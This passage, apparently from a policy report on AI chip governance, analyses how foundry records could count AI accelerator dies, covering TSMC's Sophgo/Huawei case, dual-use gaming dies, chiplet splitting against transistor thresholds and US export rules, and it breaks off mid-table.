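TSMC said that it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. This could be true in a narrow sense, because its sales records for those years would list Sophgo as the buyer. According to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025), TSMC said in April 2025, months after the discovery, that it had a limited view of the final users of its chips. It also warned in the same passage that business partners or outsiders could divert its chips to get around the rules.

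### The investigation and the unpaid fine

In November 2024, the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping China any chips made at 7 nm or below that could be used for AI. In January 2025, it added Sophgo to the restricted trade list that already included Huawei.

The department was also investigating TSMC. *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (Claims Journal, 2025), another Reuters report, put the possible penalty at $1 billion or more, because the law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. The department usually starts by sending the company a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and gives it 30 days to respond. TSMC said it was cooperating.

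No charging letter or settlement with TSMC had become public by late November 2026, though some later accounts treat the fine as decided. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) wrote in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis from SemiAnalysis, that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion". In December 2025, the House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the Commerce Department for holding TSMC accountable. But in February 2026, BIS (2026) described a $252 million settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials as its second-highest penalty ever. TSMC can't have paid $1 billion by then, because the disk drive maker Seagate's $300 million penalty in 2023 already ranked above that settlement. Moolenaar still called TSMC's penalty "potential" in August 2026.

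Any settlement could be much smaller than the maximum. Seagate shipped over $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei, so the same formula would have allowed a fine of about $2.2 billion, but Seagate paid about a seventh of that.

### How many dies did TSMC make?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published an early estimate in March 2025 in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. A month later, Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, gave Reuters a higher figure, and SemiAnalysis published a similar one the following week. *The H20 Problem*, by the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, has the widest count.

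| Source | Estimate | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | More than 2 million | Dies for the Ascend 910B | What government officials told CSIS |
| Heim, in Claims Journal | Nearly 3 million | Dies matching Sophgo's design | Not explained in the report |
| Patel and colleagues | 2.9 million | Dies for the Ascend 910B and 910C | Apparently SemiAnalysis's own model |
| IFP | Over 3 million | AI dies for Chinese firms in general | Not comparable, because it covers more than Huawei |

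These figures are consistent, since 2.9 million is also "more than 2 million", but they may not be independent. Heim and SemiAnalysis could have relied on the same information, and the House committee was probably repeating one of them when it wrote of "nearly three million chips" in December.

Here too, sources don't consistently distinguish dies from chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes CSIS as writing about logic dies, but the headline calls them AI chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also gives the figure as "more than 2 million chips". The difference matters because the Ascend 910C, Huawei's later accelerator, uses two of these dies. Patel and colleagues calculate that 2.9 million dies are enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, or 1.85 million accelerators. This calculation uses every die, so it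 doesn't allow for packaging losses.

The $500 million is consistent with a total near either 2 million or 3 million dies. If a 7 nm wafer cost $10,000 and the die measured 650 square millimeters, both rough assumptions, the money would buy 50,000 wafers with about 83 gross dies each. About 70 percent of those dies would have to work to produce 2.9 million good ones, and 48 percent to produce 2 million. At $12,500 per wafer, the required yields rise to 88 and 61 percent.

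The $500 million figure may be less reliable than it looks. Moolenaar took it from SemiAnalysis, which published it eight days after Reuters reported the possible $1 billion fine. Since the maximum fine is twice the value of the transactions, someone could have arrived at $500 million by halving the fine. TSMC could answer the question from its invoices and wafer maps, without assumptions.

By SemiAnalysis's figures, a 910C performs about 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 0.79 times as many as an H100. If Huawei put all 2.9 million dies into 910Cs, it would have 1.45 million accelerators with the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s. With 2 million dies, it would have the computing power of about 790,000 H100s. Both totals fall within Epoch AI's range for all the accelerators smuggled into China by the end of 2025, so one false customer may have supplied as much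 computing power as all the smugglers combined.

Huawei could store the dies for later use. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) describes the stock as a die bank. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had also stockpiled enough HBM for 1.6 million 910Cs. An inspector who looked only at data centers in 2024 would have missed dies that TSMC had already made but that didn't reach customers until 2025.

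### A correct number with a wrong label

A die count can be wrong because dies are missing from the total, or because it includes every die but labels some with the wrong owner or purpose. TSMC almost certainly had the correct number of dies for Sophgo's orders, because it billed for the wafers. An auditor reconciling the dies might have found none missing.

The harm a wrong label does depends on the purpose of the count. If a treaty capped the world's production of AI dies, Sophgo's dies would count toward the cap no matter who received them, as long as TSMC classified them as AI dies. If the treaty gave each country or company its own limit, the customer's name would also matter. An export control depends on both the die's classification and the customer's name, and in this case the name was false. What Sophgo told TSMC about the chip's purpose and speed isn't public, though Moolenaar wrote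 that before 2025 front companies could simply lie about both.

### Which records could have exposed the orders?

TSMC's best chance to catch the problem was to examine the design file. Heim told Reuters that the design was for AI, and that TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China, especially given the risk of diversion to a company like Huawei. On his account, TSMC could have refused the order without knowing about Huawei, because it had the design and knew that Sophgo was Chinese.

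TSMC had made earlier Ascend chips, so its engineers may have been able to compare the new layout with the old ones. Their chances of recognizing it would have depended on how much of the old designs Huawei had reused and whether the contract allowed them to make the comparison.

TSMC could reply that the export rules depended on a performance score, and that a foundry has to rely on the customer for that score. One of these dies scores about 6,250 at the speed it reaches in a 910C, which is above the threshold of 4,800, but it would score below the threshold if the customer declared a speed a quarter lower. This is a reasonable defense under the export rules, but it doesn't apply to counting the dies, which doesn't require the score.

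There were warning signs about Sophgo, but they pointed to Bitmain rather than Huawei. TechSpot argued that Sophgo's links with Bitmain should have raised suspicions. Taiwanese prosecutors had raided Bitmain's operations in 2021 over the illegal recruitment of chip engineers, and four defendants later pleaded guilty. In 2023, Sophgo wrote to the US communications regulator from a Bitmain email address. The link to Bitmain could also have provided an innocent explanation for the design, since a Taiwanese research institute reported in August 2024 that Bitmain wanted to compete with Nvidia and AMD in AI chips.

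The size of the orders might have been more revealing. If Sophgo had been buying 2.9 million accelerator dies for itself, it would have had between 1.45 and 2.9 million accelerators to sell, depending on whether each used one die or two. By comparison, Amazon's own figure for Trainium2 was 1.4 million. A supplier that large should have well-known customers with data centers full of its products. TSMC could have asked Sophgo to name its largest buyers and then called them. This check requires no access to the design, though it works better after a year of large orders than at the first order.

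Most of the other production records would not have helped. Nobody needed to falsify the lot histories, wafer maps or scrap logs, so they could all have been accurate. The shipping record might have listed only a legitimate packager. Electronic chip IDs, if the dies had them, could have linked a Huawei accelerator to Sophgo's order, but only after someone obtained the accelerator and read the ID.

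### Have the checks improved since?

The Sophgo case is a single failure from before the 2025 rule, and it is weak evidence that exactly the same orders would get through now. Under the rule, TSMC would need a license to fill them, whatever Sophgo declared. A company headquartered in China can't become an approved or authorized designer. A packager's statement couldn't clear the orders either, because the dies would exceed the rule's limit of 30 billion transistors. At about 90 million transistors per square millimeter, a 7 nm die reaches that limit at roughly 330 square millimeters, half the size assumed above.

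TSMC also seems to have become more careful. Moolenaar wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, the foundries had followed the rule since it took effect. He also wrote that TSMC had cut ties with other firms over similar concerns, though this suggests that Sophgo may not have been the only doubtful customer.

The 2025 rule offers less protection against a new front company that registers in Taiwan or an allied country and hides its owner, because it still relies on the foundry to find that owner. Doubt about the rule's license requirement, which lasted from May 2025 to November 2026, may have made it easier for such a company to order chips. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that foundries could once again supply unvetted intermediaries. A month earlier, Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim had warned that subsidiaries of Chinese firms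 could order custom chips from foundries, the Miami Herald reported. Moolenaar was less alarmed than Warren and thought many companies were still applying for licenses where the rule required them, but he also wanted BIS to clarify the requirement.

The lack of another known case is also only weak evidence that the checks work. An outside company discovered the Sophgo dies by opening a commercial Huawei product, and TSMC acted after hearing about it. If outsiders catch one false customer in three, three false customers would produce one known case on average. Outsiders would be even less likely to catch a government that kept its accelerators in a secret data center, because no teardown firm could buy one. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis mentioned a rumor that Huawei was still getting TSMC wafers through another company, but it couldn't verify this, so the rumor adds little evidence.

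BIS is in a much better position to judge. Warren asked it for the vetting forms and quarterly reports that foundries had filed since May 2025, and Moolenaar asked whether it had found any diversion caused by failures to follow the rule. An auditor could check whether the largest customers in those files each sell roughly as many chips as they buy.

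## How should a die sold both for gaming and for data centers be counted?

TSMC's records named the wrong company for Sophgo's dies because someone concealed the real buyer, but some dies are hard to label even when everyone is honest. Nvidia sells its largest graphics dies for gaming PCs, professional workstations, and data centers. TSMC makes the dies for all three on the same wafers, using the same mask set.

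### One die, many products

The AD102 was the largest die in Nvidia's Ada generation of 2022. Nvidia's technical description of that generation lists it in both the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card, and the L40, a server card. Nvidia later released another server card, the L40S, which PNY's *NVIDIA L40S* advertises for training and running large language models. Puget Systems' *NVIDIA L40S 48GB* lists the card with 18,176 CUDA cores, Nvidia's name for its small arithmetic units. The next-largest Ada die has only 10,240, so the L40S must also contain an AD102.

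Nvidia uses the GB202, the successor to the AD102, in six products. One is the RTX 5090 gaming card. Nvidia's paper on its professional cards lists the die in the RTX PRO 5000 and in two workstation versions of the RTX PRO 6000, which also comes in a server edition. The sixth is the RTX 5090D, a gaming card for China, according to TweakTown's *Check out these beautiful die shots of NVIDIA's new Blackwell GB202 GPU*.

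| | RTX 4090 | L40 | RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 6000 (workstation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Gaming | Servers | Gaming | Workstations |
| Die | AD102 | AD102 | GB202 | GB202 |
| Die area (mm²) | 608.5 | 608.5 | 750 | 750 |
| Transistors (billions) | 76.3 | 76.3 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| Computing blocks in use | 128 of 144 | 142 of 144 | 170 of 192 | 188 of 192 |
| Memory (GB) | 24 | 48 | 32 | 96 |
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 165 | 181 | 210 | 504 |
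| Total processing performance | 5,285 | 2,896 | 6,704 | 8,061 |

Existing tests for AI chips classify these dies differently. Scher and colleagues identify AI chips partly by their HBM, which none of these cards has. Red Flag 19 misses them for the same reason. But both dies have far more than 30 billion transistors, the count at which a packager's attestation is no longer enough under BIS's 2025 rule. An inspector sorting dies by size would also pick them out, since the GB202 is nearly as large as the H100's die.

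### What separates a gaming card from a server card

The first difference is the number of computing blocks that Nvidia leaves switched on. Faults probably explain only a little of this difference. Under the assumptions of the earlier H100 binning example, at 0.10 defects per square centimeter, a saleable GB202 has 0.45 faulty blocks on average, and over 99.9 percent of saleable dies have four or fewer, few enough for the professional RTX PRO 6000.

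The real share is lower, because some dies are too slow or use too much power. Others may have a faulty section of cache, the fast memory on the die. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* lists 96 MB of cache for the RTX 5090 and 128 MB for the RTX PRO 6000. Even so, many gaming dies could probably have become professional cards, and Nvidia divides dies between the two uses mainly by what it can sell. An inspector therefore can't tell from wafer maps how many server cards a batch will produce.

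Nvidia also limits how fast gaming cards multiply matrices. A chip multiplying 16-bit numbers can add up the results in 16 bits or, more accurately, in 32 bits, as AI training usually requires. The RTX PRO 6000 performs 504 trillion operations per second either way. The RTX 5090 performs 419 trillion when adding in 16 bits but only half that when adding in 32 bits. Its fewer blocks and lower clock speed account exactly for the gap between 504 and 419 trillion, so the halving is a separate restriction.

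There is a similar gap between two professional cards, the L40 and the RTX 6000 Ada. Both use 142 blocks of an AD102, but the RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card, is twice as fast on 16-bit matrices. A foundry that knew the die and the number of working blocks could still misjudge the computing power by a factor of two.

The remaining differences lie outside the die. The server cards have more memory than the gaming cards that use the same die, so they can hold larger AI models. They have no fans and depend on the server's cooling. The server edition of the RTX PRO 6000 has display connectors, but Nvidia disables them at the factory, according to Puget Systems' *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition 96GB*. Since the end of 2017, Nvidia's GeForce driver license has forbidden most uses of the drivers in data centers.

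The RTX 4090 lacks NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, and the L40S datasheet from Nvidia (2024) lists no support for it either, so NVLink does not separate the gaming market from the data-center market. Large accelerators such as the H100 use NVLink to exchange data. Without it, both cards are awkward for the largest training runs, where thousands of chips must exchange data constantly.

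Owners can undo some of these differences. They can easily replace a cooler, but they can't restore blocks that Nvidia has fused off in an RTX 5090. Adding memory takes specialist equipment, but workshops in China have sold RTX 4090s with their memory doubled to 48 GB. Owners can sometimes remove limits set in software, and Puget Systems notes that Nvidia's own tools can turn the L40S's display outputs back on. The license terms are the weakest barrier, because a card works the same when its owner violates them.

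### How US rules treat these dies

The export rules classify finished products, taking into account what the seller says each one is for. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has applied three criteria to more than 900 products: total processing performance, performance density, and whether the maker "designed or marketed" the chip for data centers.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the current performance measure, replacing an earlier one after companies complained that nobody had defined an "operation". A chip for data centers falls into 3A090.a if it scores at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of 5.92 or more. A chip not designed or marketed for data centers is exempt if it scores below 4,800, whatever its performance density.

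The exemption makes a large difference. The RTX 4080, a smaller gaming card, scores 3,119 on a die of 378.6 square millimeters, for a density of 8.2. It would fall into 3A090.a as a data center product but is exempt as a gaming card.

The RTX 4090 performs 660.6 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 5,285, too high for the exemption. The rules included a way to ship such gaming chips to China after notifying BIS, but Nvidia withdrew the card from China and replaced it in December 2023 with the RTX 4090 D. The new card used the same AD102 die with 114 blocks switched on, compared with 128 in the original. At the original's clock speed, it would score about 4,700.

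For the RTX 5090D, Nvidia instead left all 170 blocks on and reduced the card's advertised AI speed by about 29 percent, which brings the score to roughly 4,750. In both cases, Nvidia changed a die's legal status after TSMC had finished making it.

BIS has been stricter about products that contain a controlled chip. Industry asked it to exempt civilian computers with a single such chip, but BIS refused because a company could then evade the rule by building the chip into something larger. It did say it would not classify a router or switch as a computer.

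Whether a chip is "designed or marketed for" data centers is a workable test for a finished product with marketing material, but it has no single answer for a wafer of GB202 dies, which are sold for both gaming and data centers. The foundry can only ask Nvidia, and TSMC may rely on Nvidia's statement because Nvidia is an approved designer. Marketing for finished products can also be unclear. For example, Nvidia advertises the RTX 4090's speed for running AI models, which is marketing for AI but not for data centers.

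### How much AI work do gaming cards do?

People clearly use gaming cards for AI work, though public evidence gives little idea of how much. Online services such as Vast.ai and RunPod rent out RTX 4090s by the hour for this purpose. In November 2023, Tom's Hardware reported that workshops in China were dismantling thousands of RTX 4090s and moving the chips onto boards better suited to servers.

At 16-bit precision, 3,000 of these cards are about as fast as 500 H100s, enough in theory to reach the draft treaty's training threshold in a little over three weeks. The cards' slower connections and smaller memories would lengthen that time, perhaps by a lot, but they matter less for running or adapting models that others have trained.

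In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider whether an international agreement should exempt gaming cards, register them or ban their sale. They think an exemption would probably be safe. Large companies avoid gaming cards for legal and practical reasons, although the cards are arguably better value than data center chips. A state that bought enough of them to matter would take a noticeable share of the market, and intelligence agencies or data center inspectors would probably find the resulting cluster.

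This argument applies better to a sudden purchase than to a slow one. Matching 10,000 H100s would take about 47,000 RTX 5090s, or about 5 percent of a million cards. Shops would notice a buyer who wanted that many in a month. A government that controlled a few distributors could buy them over three years, and the purchases would look like ordinary demand. The cards would still be a poor substitute for 10,000 H100s in a single training run.

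### One million dies under three rules

Suppose TSMC makes one million working GB202 dies for Nvidia, which would take about 19,000 wafers at the yield assumed above. Nvidia puts 800,000 into gaming cards and 100,000 each into workstation and server cards. These numbers are invented. For simplicity, all the gaming cards are RTX 5090s, and all the others are as fast as the RTX PRO 6000 in the table.

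An inspector could count every such die as an AI accelerator, count none of them, or divide them according to Nvidia's sales records.

| Rule | Accelerators counted | H100-equivalents counted |
|---|---|---|
| Count every die | 1,000,000 | 212,000 to 509,000 |
| Count none | 0 | 0 |
| Divide by sales records | 100,000 | 51,000 |

TSMC's wafer maps are equally consistent with all three rows. From foundry records alone, the number of accelerators could be anything from zero to a million. The first row gives a range because the inspector doesn't know the products' speeds. The dies would have the computing power of 212,000 H100s if they all became gaming cards, and 509,000 if they all became RTX PRO 6000s. The true total for the invented order, across all three markets, is equivalent to about 271,000 H100s.

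The foundry's count is right to within a factor of 2.4 if the agreement is meant to limit all computing power that could run AI, but it is almost useless by itself if the agreement is meant to limit only computing power in data centers.

Counts based on sales records are also somewhat uncertain. Including the workstation cards, which are as fast as the server cards in this example, would double the figure in the third row. If 5 percent of the gaming cards ended up in data centers, they would add about 8,500 H100-equivalents. That is a sixth of the official figure and enough for about 530 clusters of the largest size the draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

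### What each rule costs

Counting every die is easy for verifiers, who need only the mask set and the wafer maps. But under a production cap, each gaming card would use up part of Nvidia's allowance. Nvidia earns far more from a professional card with the same die, so it would probably make fewer gaming cards and charge more for them. The draft treaty's tracking of chips to declared data centers would also make little sense for gaming cards, since most of them end up in homes.

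If none of these dies were counted, gamers would lose nothing and Nvidia would not have to share its sales records. But the count would omit the L40S and the server edition of the RTX PRO 6000, which Nvidia openly sells for AI. Nvidia's *Where AI and Graphics Converge* describes the server edition as designed to run around the clock in data centers. A designer could also easily exploit the rule by adding display and ray-tracing circuits to its next accelerator and selling a few thousand as gaming cards, which would exempt the whole design.

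Using sales records to divide the dies between gaming and data centers puts most of the burden on designers and verifiers. Nvidia would have to reveal how many of each product it sells and to whom, which its competitors would want to know. Many gaming dies also pass through companies such as Asus, which build the cards and sell them to distributors, so verifiers would have to trace these dies through more companies than they would for an H100.

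Aarne and Petrie suggest asking distributors for documents showing that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers. If 5 percent of the cards went elsewhere and the documents were honest, a sample of 60 would include at least one of those cards about 95 percent of the time. Detecting a 1 percent diversion with the same confidence would take a sample of about 300. This is far less work than searching a fab for hidden lots, but it would miss cards with forged receipts and cards that real gamers resold soon after buying them.

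They also mention that governments could separate the two markets in hardware by putting a small tax on consumer chips that run arbitrary software or have very fast networking. Most consumer chips would then come to resemble game consoles, which are hard to use for anything but games. Gamers might not mind, but students, hobbyists and small research groups would lose more, because they use these cards for the freedom to program them.

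Dividing by sales is probably the best of the three rules if inspectors also check the figures against the foundry's total. Nvidia could misstate how many dies went to each market, but its figures for gaming, workstation and server cards, plus dies in stock or scrapped, would have to add up to the million that TSMC made. To hide 50,000 server cards, it would have to report 50,000 gaming cards that don't exist, and those would be missing from distributors' records.

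This check works only if the dies are sold. Tesla designs both the AI5 chip and the robots that are due to use it first. If Tesla also put the AI5 into its own data centers, it could move dies between robots and data centers without selling them, so an inspector would have to count robots instead of sales.

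## Can splitting an accelerator into chiplets defeat a threshold set per die?

A threshold set per die would miss accelerators that are already on sale. AMD's MI300X, released in December 2023, has higher rated performance than an H100, yet each of its twelve processor dies probably has fewer than 15 billion transistors. These dies are chiplets, small dies designed to work together in one package. AMD used them for ordinary engineering reasons, but another designer could use them to stay below a threshold.

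### What is inside an MI300X

Eight of the twelve dies do the computing. Each measures about 115 square millimeters, and TSMC makes them on its 5 nm node. The other four are base dies of about 370 square millimeters each, made on the older 6 nm node. They hold cache and the circuits that connect to memory and to other chips. TSMC also assembles the package. It bonds two computing dies on top of each base die, then mounts the four base dies beside eight stacks of HBM.

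AMD gives a total of 153 billion transistors. A sister product, the MI300A, allows a rough breakdown. It has the same base dies but replaces two of the computing chiplets with three CPU chiplets, and its total is 146 billion. If each CPU chiplet has about 6.6 billion transistors, like AMD's other CPU chiplets of that generation, the two computing chiplets they replace have about 27 billion, or about 13 billion each. That leaves about 12 billion for each base die.

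Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because any threshold low enough to cover AMD's computing chiplet would also cover current phone processors. By the density estimate that US rules use, the chiplet has about 16 billion transistors. A 100-square-millimeter phone processor has 14 billion at 5 nm and 20 billion at 3 nm.

### Why designers split their chips

Splitting an accelerator into chiplets saves silicon because the small dies can be tested before assembly and only the bad ones thrown away. At 0.10 defects per square centimeter, the simple yield model gives a defect-free share of 45 percent for 800-square-millimeter dies and 90 percent for 100-square-millimeter ones. Without testing before assembly, splitting would gain nothing, because the chance that eight small dies are all good is also 45 percent. With it, one wafer provides 579 good small dies, enough for 72 sets of eight,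 compared with 29 good large dies. Spare computing blocks narrow the gap. Under the assumptions of the earlier H100 example, a wafer would provide about 77 usable sets or 47 usable large dies.

Some designs also have to be split because they are too large for a lithography machine to print as one ordinary die. The MI300X has about 2,400 square millimeters of processor silicon, nearly three times the exposure limit.

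Using chiplets also reduces costs. Cache and connection circuits shrink very little on newer nodes, so AMD makes them on an older, cheaper one. AMD can also use the same computing chiplet in several products, which spreads the cost of the design and masks. This reuse makes the foundry's records harder to interpret, because chiplets from a single wafer could end up in either the MI300X or the MI300A.

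AMD has continued with this approach:

| | MI300X | MI355X | MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year released or presented | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Processor dies | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Process nodes | 5 and 6 nm | 3 and 6 nm | 2 and 3 nm |
| Transistors (billions) | 153 | 185 | 320 |
| Average per die (billions) | 13 | 19 | 27 |

Even in the MI455X, the average die has fewer than 30 billion transistors, although some of its dies may have more.

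### A B200 in eight pieces

Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell accelerator, has 208 billion transistors in two dies of roughly 800 square millimeters each. Suppose a designer divided the same circuits into eight equal chiplets instead.

| | Two dies | Eight chiplets |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per die (billions) | 104 | 26 |
| Dies above a 30-billion line | 2 | 0 |
| All processor dies | 2 | 8 |
| Total silicon area (mm²) | 1,600 | 1,600 |
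| Total transistors (billions) | 208 | 208 |
| Total processing performance | 36,000 | 36,000 |

An order of one million accelerators could use two dies per accelerator, each above the threshold, or eight, each below it. An inspector who counted only dies above the threshold would find two million in the first case and none in the second. An inspector who counted every processor die would find two million in the first case and eight million in the second. Computing power is the same in both cases, so neither count is a useful measure of it.

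The totals in the last three rows are more stable. Real chiplets need extra circuits to communicate with one another, so splitting would raise the area and transistor count somewhat. If the extra circuits added 10 percent, each chiplet would have 28.6 billion transistors, still below the threshold, and the package would have 229 billion.

One weakness of measuring area instead of transistors is that area shrinks when a design moves to a denser process. At the rough densities given in earlier sections, the B200 could fit into about 1,120 square millimeters if it moved from 5 nm to 3 nm. An inspector adding up area would record a 30 percent drop, even though the accelerator was no less capable.

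### How US rules add up the pieces

The Bureau of Industry and Security anticipated this problem in its January 2025 foundry rule. Its limit of 30 billion transistors applies to the finished package, using what the rule calls the "aggregated approximated transistor count":

aggregated count = (density₁ × area₁) + (density₂ × area₂) + …

The sum has one term for each logic die made at 16 or 14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface. For the eight-chiplet B200, at 140 million transistors per square millimeter, each term is 28 billion transistors and the total is 224 billion, more than seven times the limit. Splitting the dies inside one package therefore does not avoid the limit.

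The formula works better as a yes-or-no test than as a count. For the MI300X, it gives about 129 billion transistors for the computing chiplets. If 6 nm fits about 105 million transistors into a square millimeter, the base dies add another 155 billion. The total of 284 billion is nearly twice AMD's figure, mostly because connection circuits are packed much less densely than the node allows. For borderline cases, BIS also lets the foundry or packager estimate the number from the design file with standard verification software. An inspector who wanted an accurate total would need to use that method routinely.

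The sum leaves out memory and any logic dies made with flat transistors on older nodes. A designer could lower the sum by moving connection circuits to an old node, but moving the computing circuits there would make the accelerator much slower and increase its power use.

The higher limits for packages without HBM apply to shipments completed in 2027 and in 2029 or later. The rule gives no higher limit for 2028, so read literally, the limit returns to 30 billion that year, which is probably a drafting error. The regulation's final paragraph on the presumption seems to contain another error, because it refers to packages "below" the limit, while BIS's explanation refers to packages exceeding it.

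These increases make little difference to a large accelerator. Even at 40 billion, a package could contain only one of the eight B200 chiplets. The HBM condition matters more for phone and laptop processors, which are growing and don't use HBM.

The November 2026 rule apparently left the limits and the formula unchanged. According to the National Law Review, it closed the packaging routes to designers in China, Singapore and the other affected countries, so a low transistor count no longer helps them. One interpretation is that the closure was meant to stop Chinese-owned front companies in Southeast Asia from dividing their chips into pieces below the limit. BIS describes the rule's purpose more generally, as oversight of companies in certain countries that use advanced chip production elsewhere. The formula already covered divided chips whose pieces end up in one package, but not those whose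 pieces stay in separate packages.

### Splitting the package too

The designer could also split the accelerator across packages, by putting each of the eight B200 chiplets in its own package and connecting the packages on a circuit board. Each package would then have 28 billion transistors by the formula. An approved packager could truthfully attest that each package is below the limit, and the foundry could then accept the customer's statement of its performance.

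BIS introduced the other US measure, performance density, in 2023 to prevent buyers from replacing a restricted chip with a larger number of smaller ones, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). It counts the area of all the logic dies with non-planar transistors. The B200's performance density is about 22, and splitting the chip doesn't change that.

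Each single-chiplet package would have a total processing performance of 4,500, just below the main threshold of 4,800. But its performance density is far above 5.92, so the lower threshold of 1,600 for data center chips applies, and all eight packages would still need licenses for China. The designer would have to divide the B200 among 23 packages to get each score below 1,600.

A designer could also lower the density by adding silicon that does little computing. Each of the eight packages would need about 760 square millimeters of counted area instead of 200, which would be expensive and would push each package's transistor count far above 30 billion. The two measures work well together in principle, because a change that lowers one tends to raise the other. In practice, the foundry usually still has to rely on the customer for the performance figure.

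### Who knows the total?

Red Flag 19 set its threshold at 50 billion transistors, so a customer could have stayed under it by ordering five dies of about 42 billion each and hiring another company to package them as a B200. The foundry would have recorded every die accurately without having any record of the accelerator. BIS warned of this kind of evasion in its 2025 rule.

When one company both makes and packages the dies, as TSMC does for the MI300X, it can calculate the total from its own records. When different companies do this work, the foundry knows the area, node and number of the dies it shipped, while the packager knows how many dies go into each package and whether the package includes HBM. The packager can also measure the dies, but it has to ask which node they were made on.

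Finding the total for a package may require asking several foundries. AMD's 2019 server processors combined 7 nm dies from TSMC with a 14 nm die from GlobalFoundries, and both kinds would count under the current formula. Neither foundry could have worked out the total alone. The designer could, but it has a reason to lie about it.

If neither the foundry nor an approved packager can confirm the total, BIS's presumption that the die is a restricted accelerator usually stands. The presumption is a sensible way to decide whether to require a license, but an inspector can't use it to count accelerators.

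A simple sum of transistors can avoid this gap. If a foundry ships 800,000 of the 26-billion-transistor chiplets, the total is 20.8 quadrillion transistors whether the packager makes 100,000 large accelerators or 800,000 small chips. The inspector needs the packager's records only to decide which dies belong in the sum, or to convert the total into a number of accelerators.

Counting different kinds of chiplet can help with that conversion, because each product uses them in fixed proportions. Suppose TSMC ships 740,000 good computing chiplets and 400,000 good base dies for AMD's MI300 family. Each package uses four base dies, so there are enough for 100,000 packages. An MI300X uses eight computing chiplets and an MI300A uses six, so AMD can use every die only by making 70,000 MI300Xs and 30,000 MI300As. AMD should then also order 90,000 CPU chiplets, three for each MI300A. Stocks and assembly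 losses would make these numbers less exact, but a large surplus of computing chiplets would give the inspector a reason to ask where they went.

This check doesn't work for identical chiplets. TSMC's records couldn't have shown how many accelerators were made from the Sophgo dies, because Huawei could use the dies singly or in pairs.

### What splitting costs

The main technical drawback of splitting an accelerator is that its dies must exchange data. The two dies of a B200 exchange up to 10 terabytes per second, so that software can treat them as one processor. Moving one bit between neighboring dies in an advanced package takes very roughly 0.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). At full speed, the link would use about 40 watts, while the whole B200 uses around 1,000. At 5 picojoules per bit, a plausible figure for connections between packages on a board, the same traffic would use 400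 watts. Nvidia's links between packages are slower, at 1.8 terabytes per second for each B200.

Splitting an accelerator into more chiplets also creates more borders between them. Two dies share one border, while eight chiplets in two rows of four share ten, and data going from one corner chiplet to the opposite one crosses four. Each crossing takes time and power, and the link circuits take up silicon that could be used for computing. AMD went from four base dies in the MI300X to two in the MI355X partly to reduce this overhead.

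Using more dies also makes assembly more likely to fail. If attaching each die succeeds 99.5 percent of the time, about 1 percent of two-die packages fail, compared with 4 percent of eight-die packages and 8 percent of sixteen-die packages. A failed package can also waste its HBM, one of the most expensive parts.

These drawbacks limit splitting but don't prevent it. Customers buy AMD accelerators with eight computing chiplets, so a government trying to evade a treaty could certainly tolerate the inefficiency. It would have more trouble with 23 separate packages per accelerator, at least for training, which needs much more communication between chips than running smaller models does.

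Packaging capacity probably limits this kind of splitting more than physics does. An eight-chiplet accelerator with fast internal links needs advanced packaging, and TSMC has most of that capacity. A customer gains nothing by splitting a design to stay under the threshold at TSMC's fab if it then sends the chiplets to TSMC's packaging plant. The danger is greater where a government has its own packagers, as China does. They may not match TSMC's scale or quality, but foreign inspectors could not see what they assemble.

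### Which unit holds up best?

Of the units a foundry can calculate, a sum of transistors holds up best against splitting. It avoids the sudden jump to zero that a per-die line produces, and it is less sensitive than area to a change of node. But the same number of transistors can provide very different amounts of computing power:

| Product | Transistors (billions) | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Speed per billion transistors |
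|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 989 | 12.4 |
| B200 | 208 | 2,250 | 10.8 |
| MI300X | 153 | 1,307 | 8.5 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 92 | 504 | 5.5 |
| RTX 5090 | 92 | 210 | 2.3 |

An inspector who applied the H100's ratio of speed to transistors to the MI300X would overestimate its speed by about 45 percent. The error would be several times larger for the RTX 5090 and larger still for CPUs. AMD's 96-core server processor of 2022 has about 90 billion transistors, more than an H100, but only a small fraction of the H100's speed on AI work. An inspector therefore still has to identify AI designs before adding up their transistors. For chiplets, this means looking at the circuits, because die size reveals so little.

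Total processing performance would be a better unit once the finished products exist, because it measures what an agreement on AI is trying to limit. BIS already uses it for data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Its limit of 12 million points is equivalent to about 333 B200s, whether each contains two dies or eight. Holland & Knight explains that the limit can be reached at one site or across several linked ones, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing the chips between linked buildings. A foundry can't apply this measure to a finished wafer on its own, because the designer may not have decided yet how fast the product will run or how many chiplets it will contain.

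## How do TSMC, Samsung and Intel differ as places to count?

An inspector who can read TSMC's lot histories and wafer maps would probably find similar records at Samsung and Intel. The companies differ more in whose chips they make, which determines who else can confirm a count. The table shows the situation in late 2026.

| | TSMC | Samsung | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
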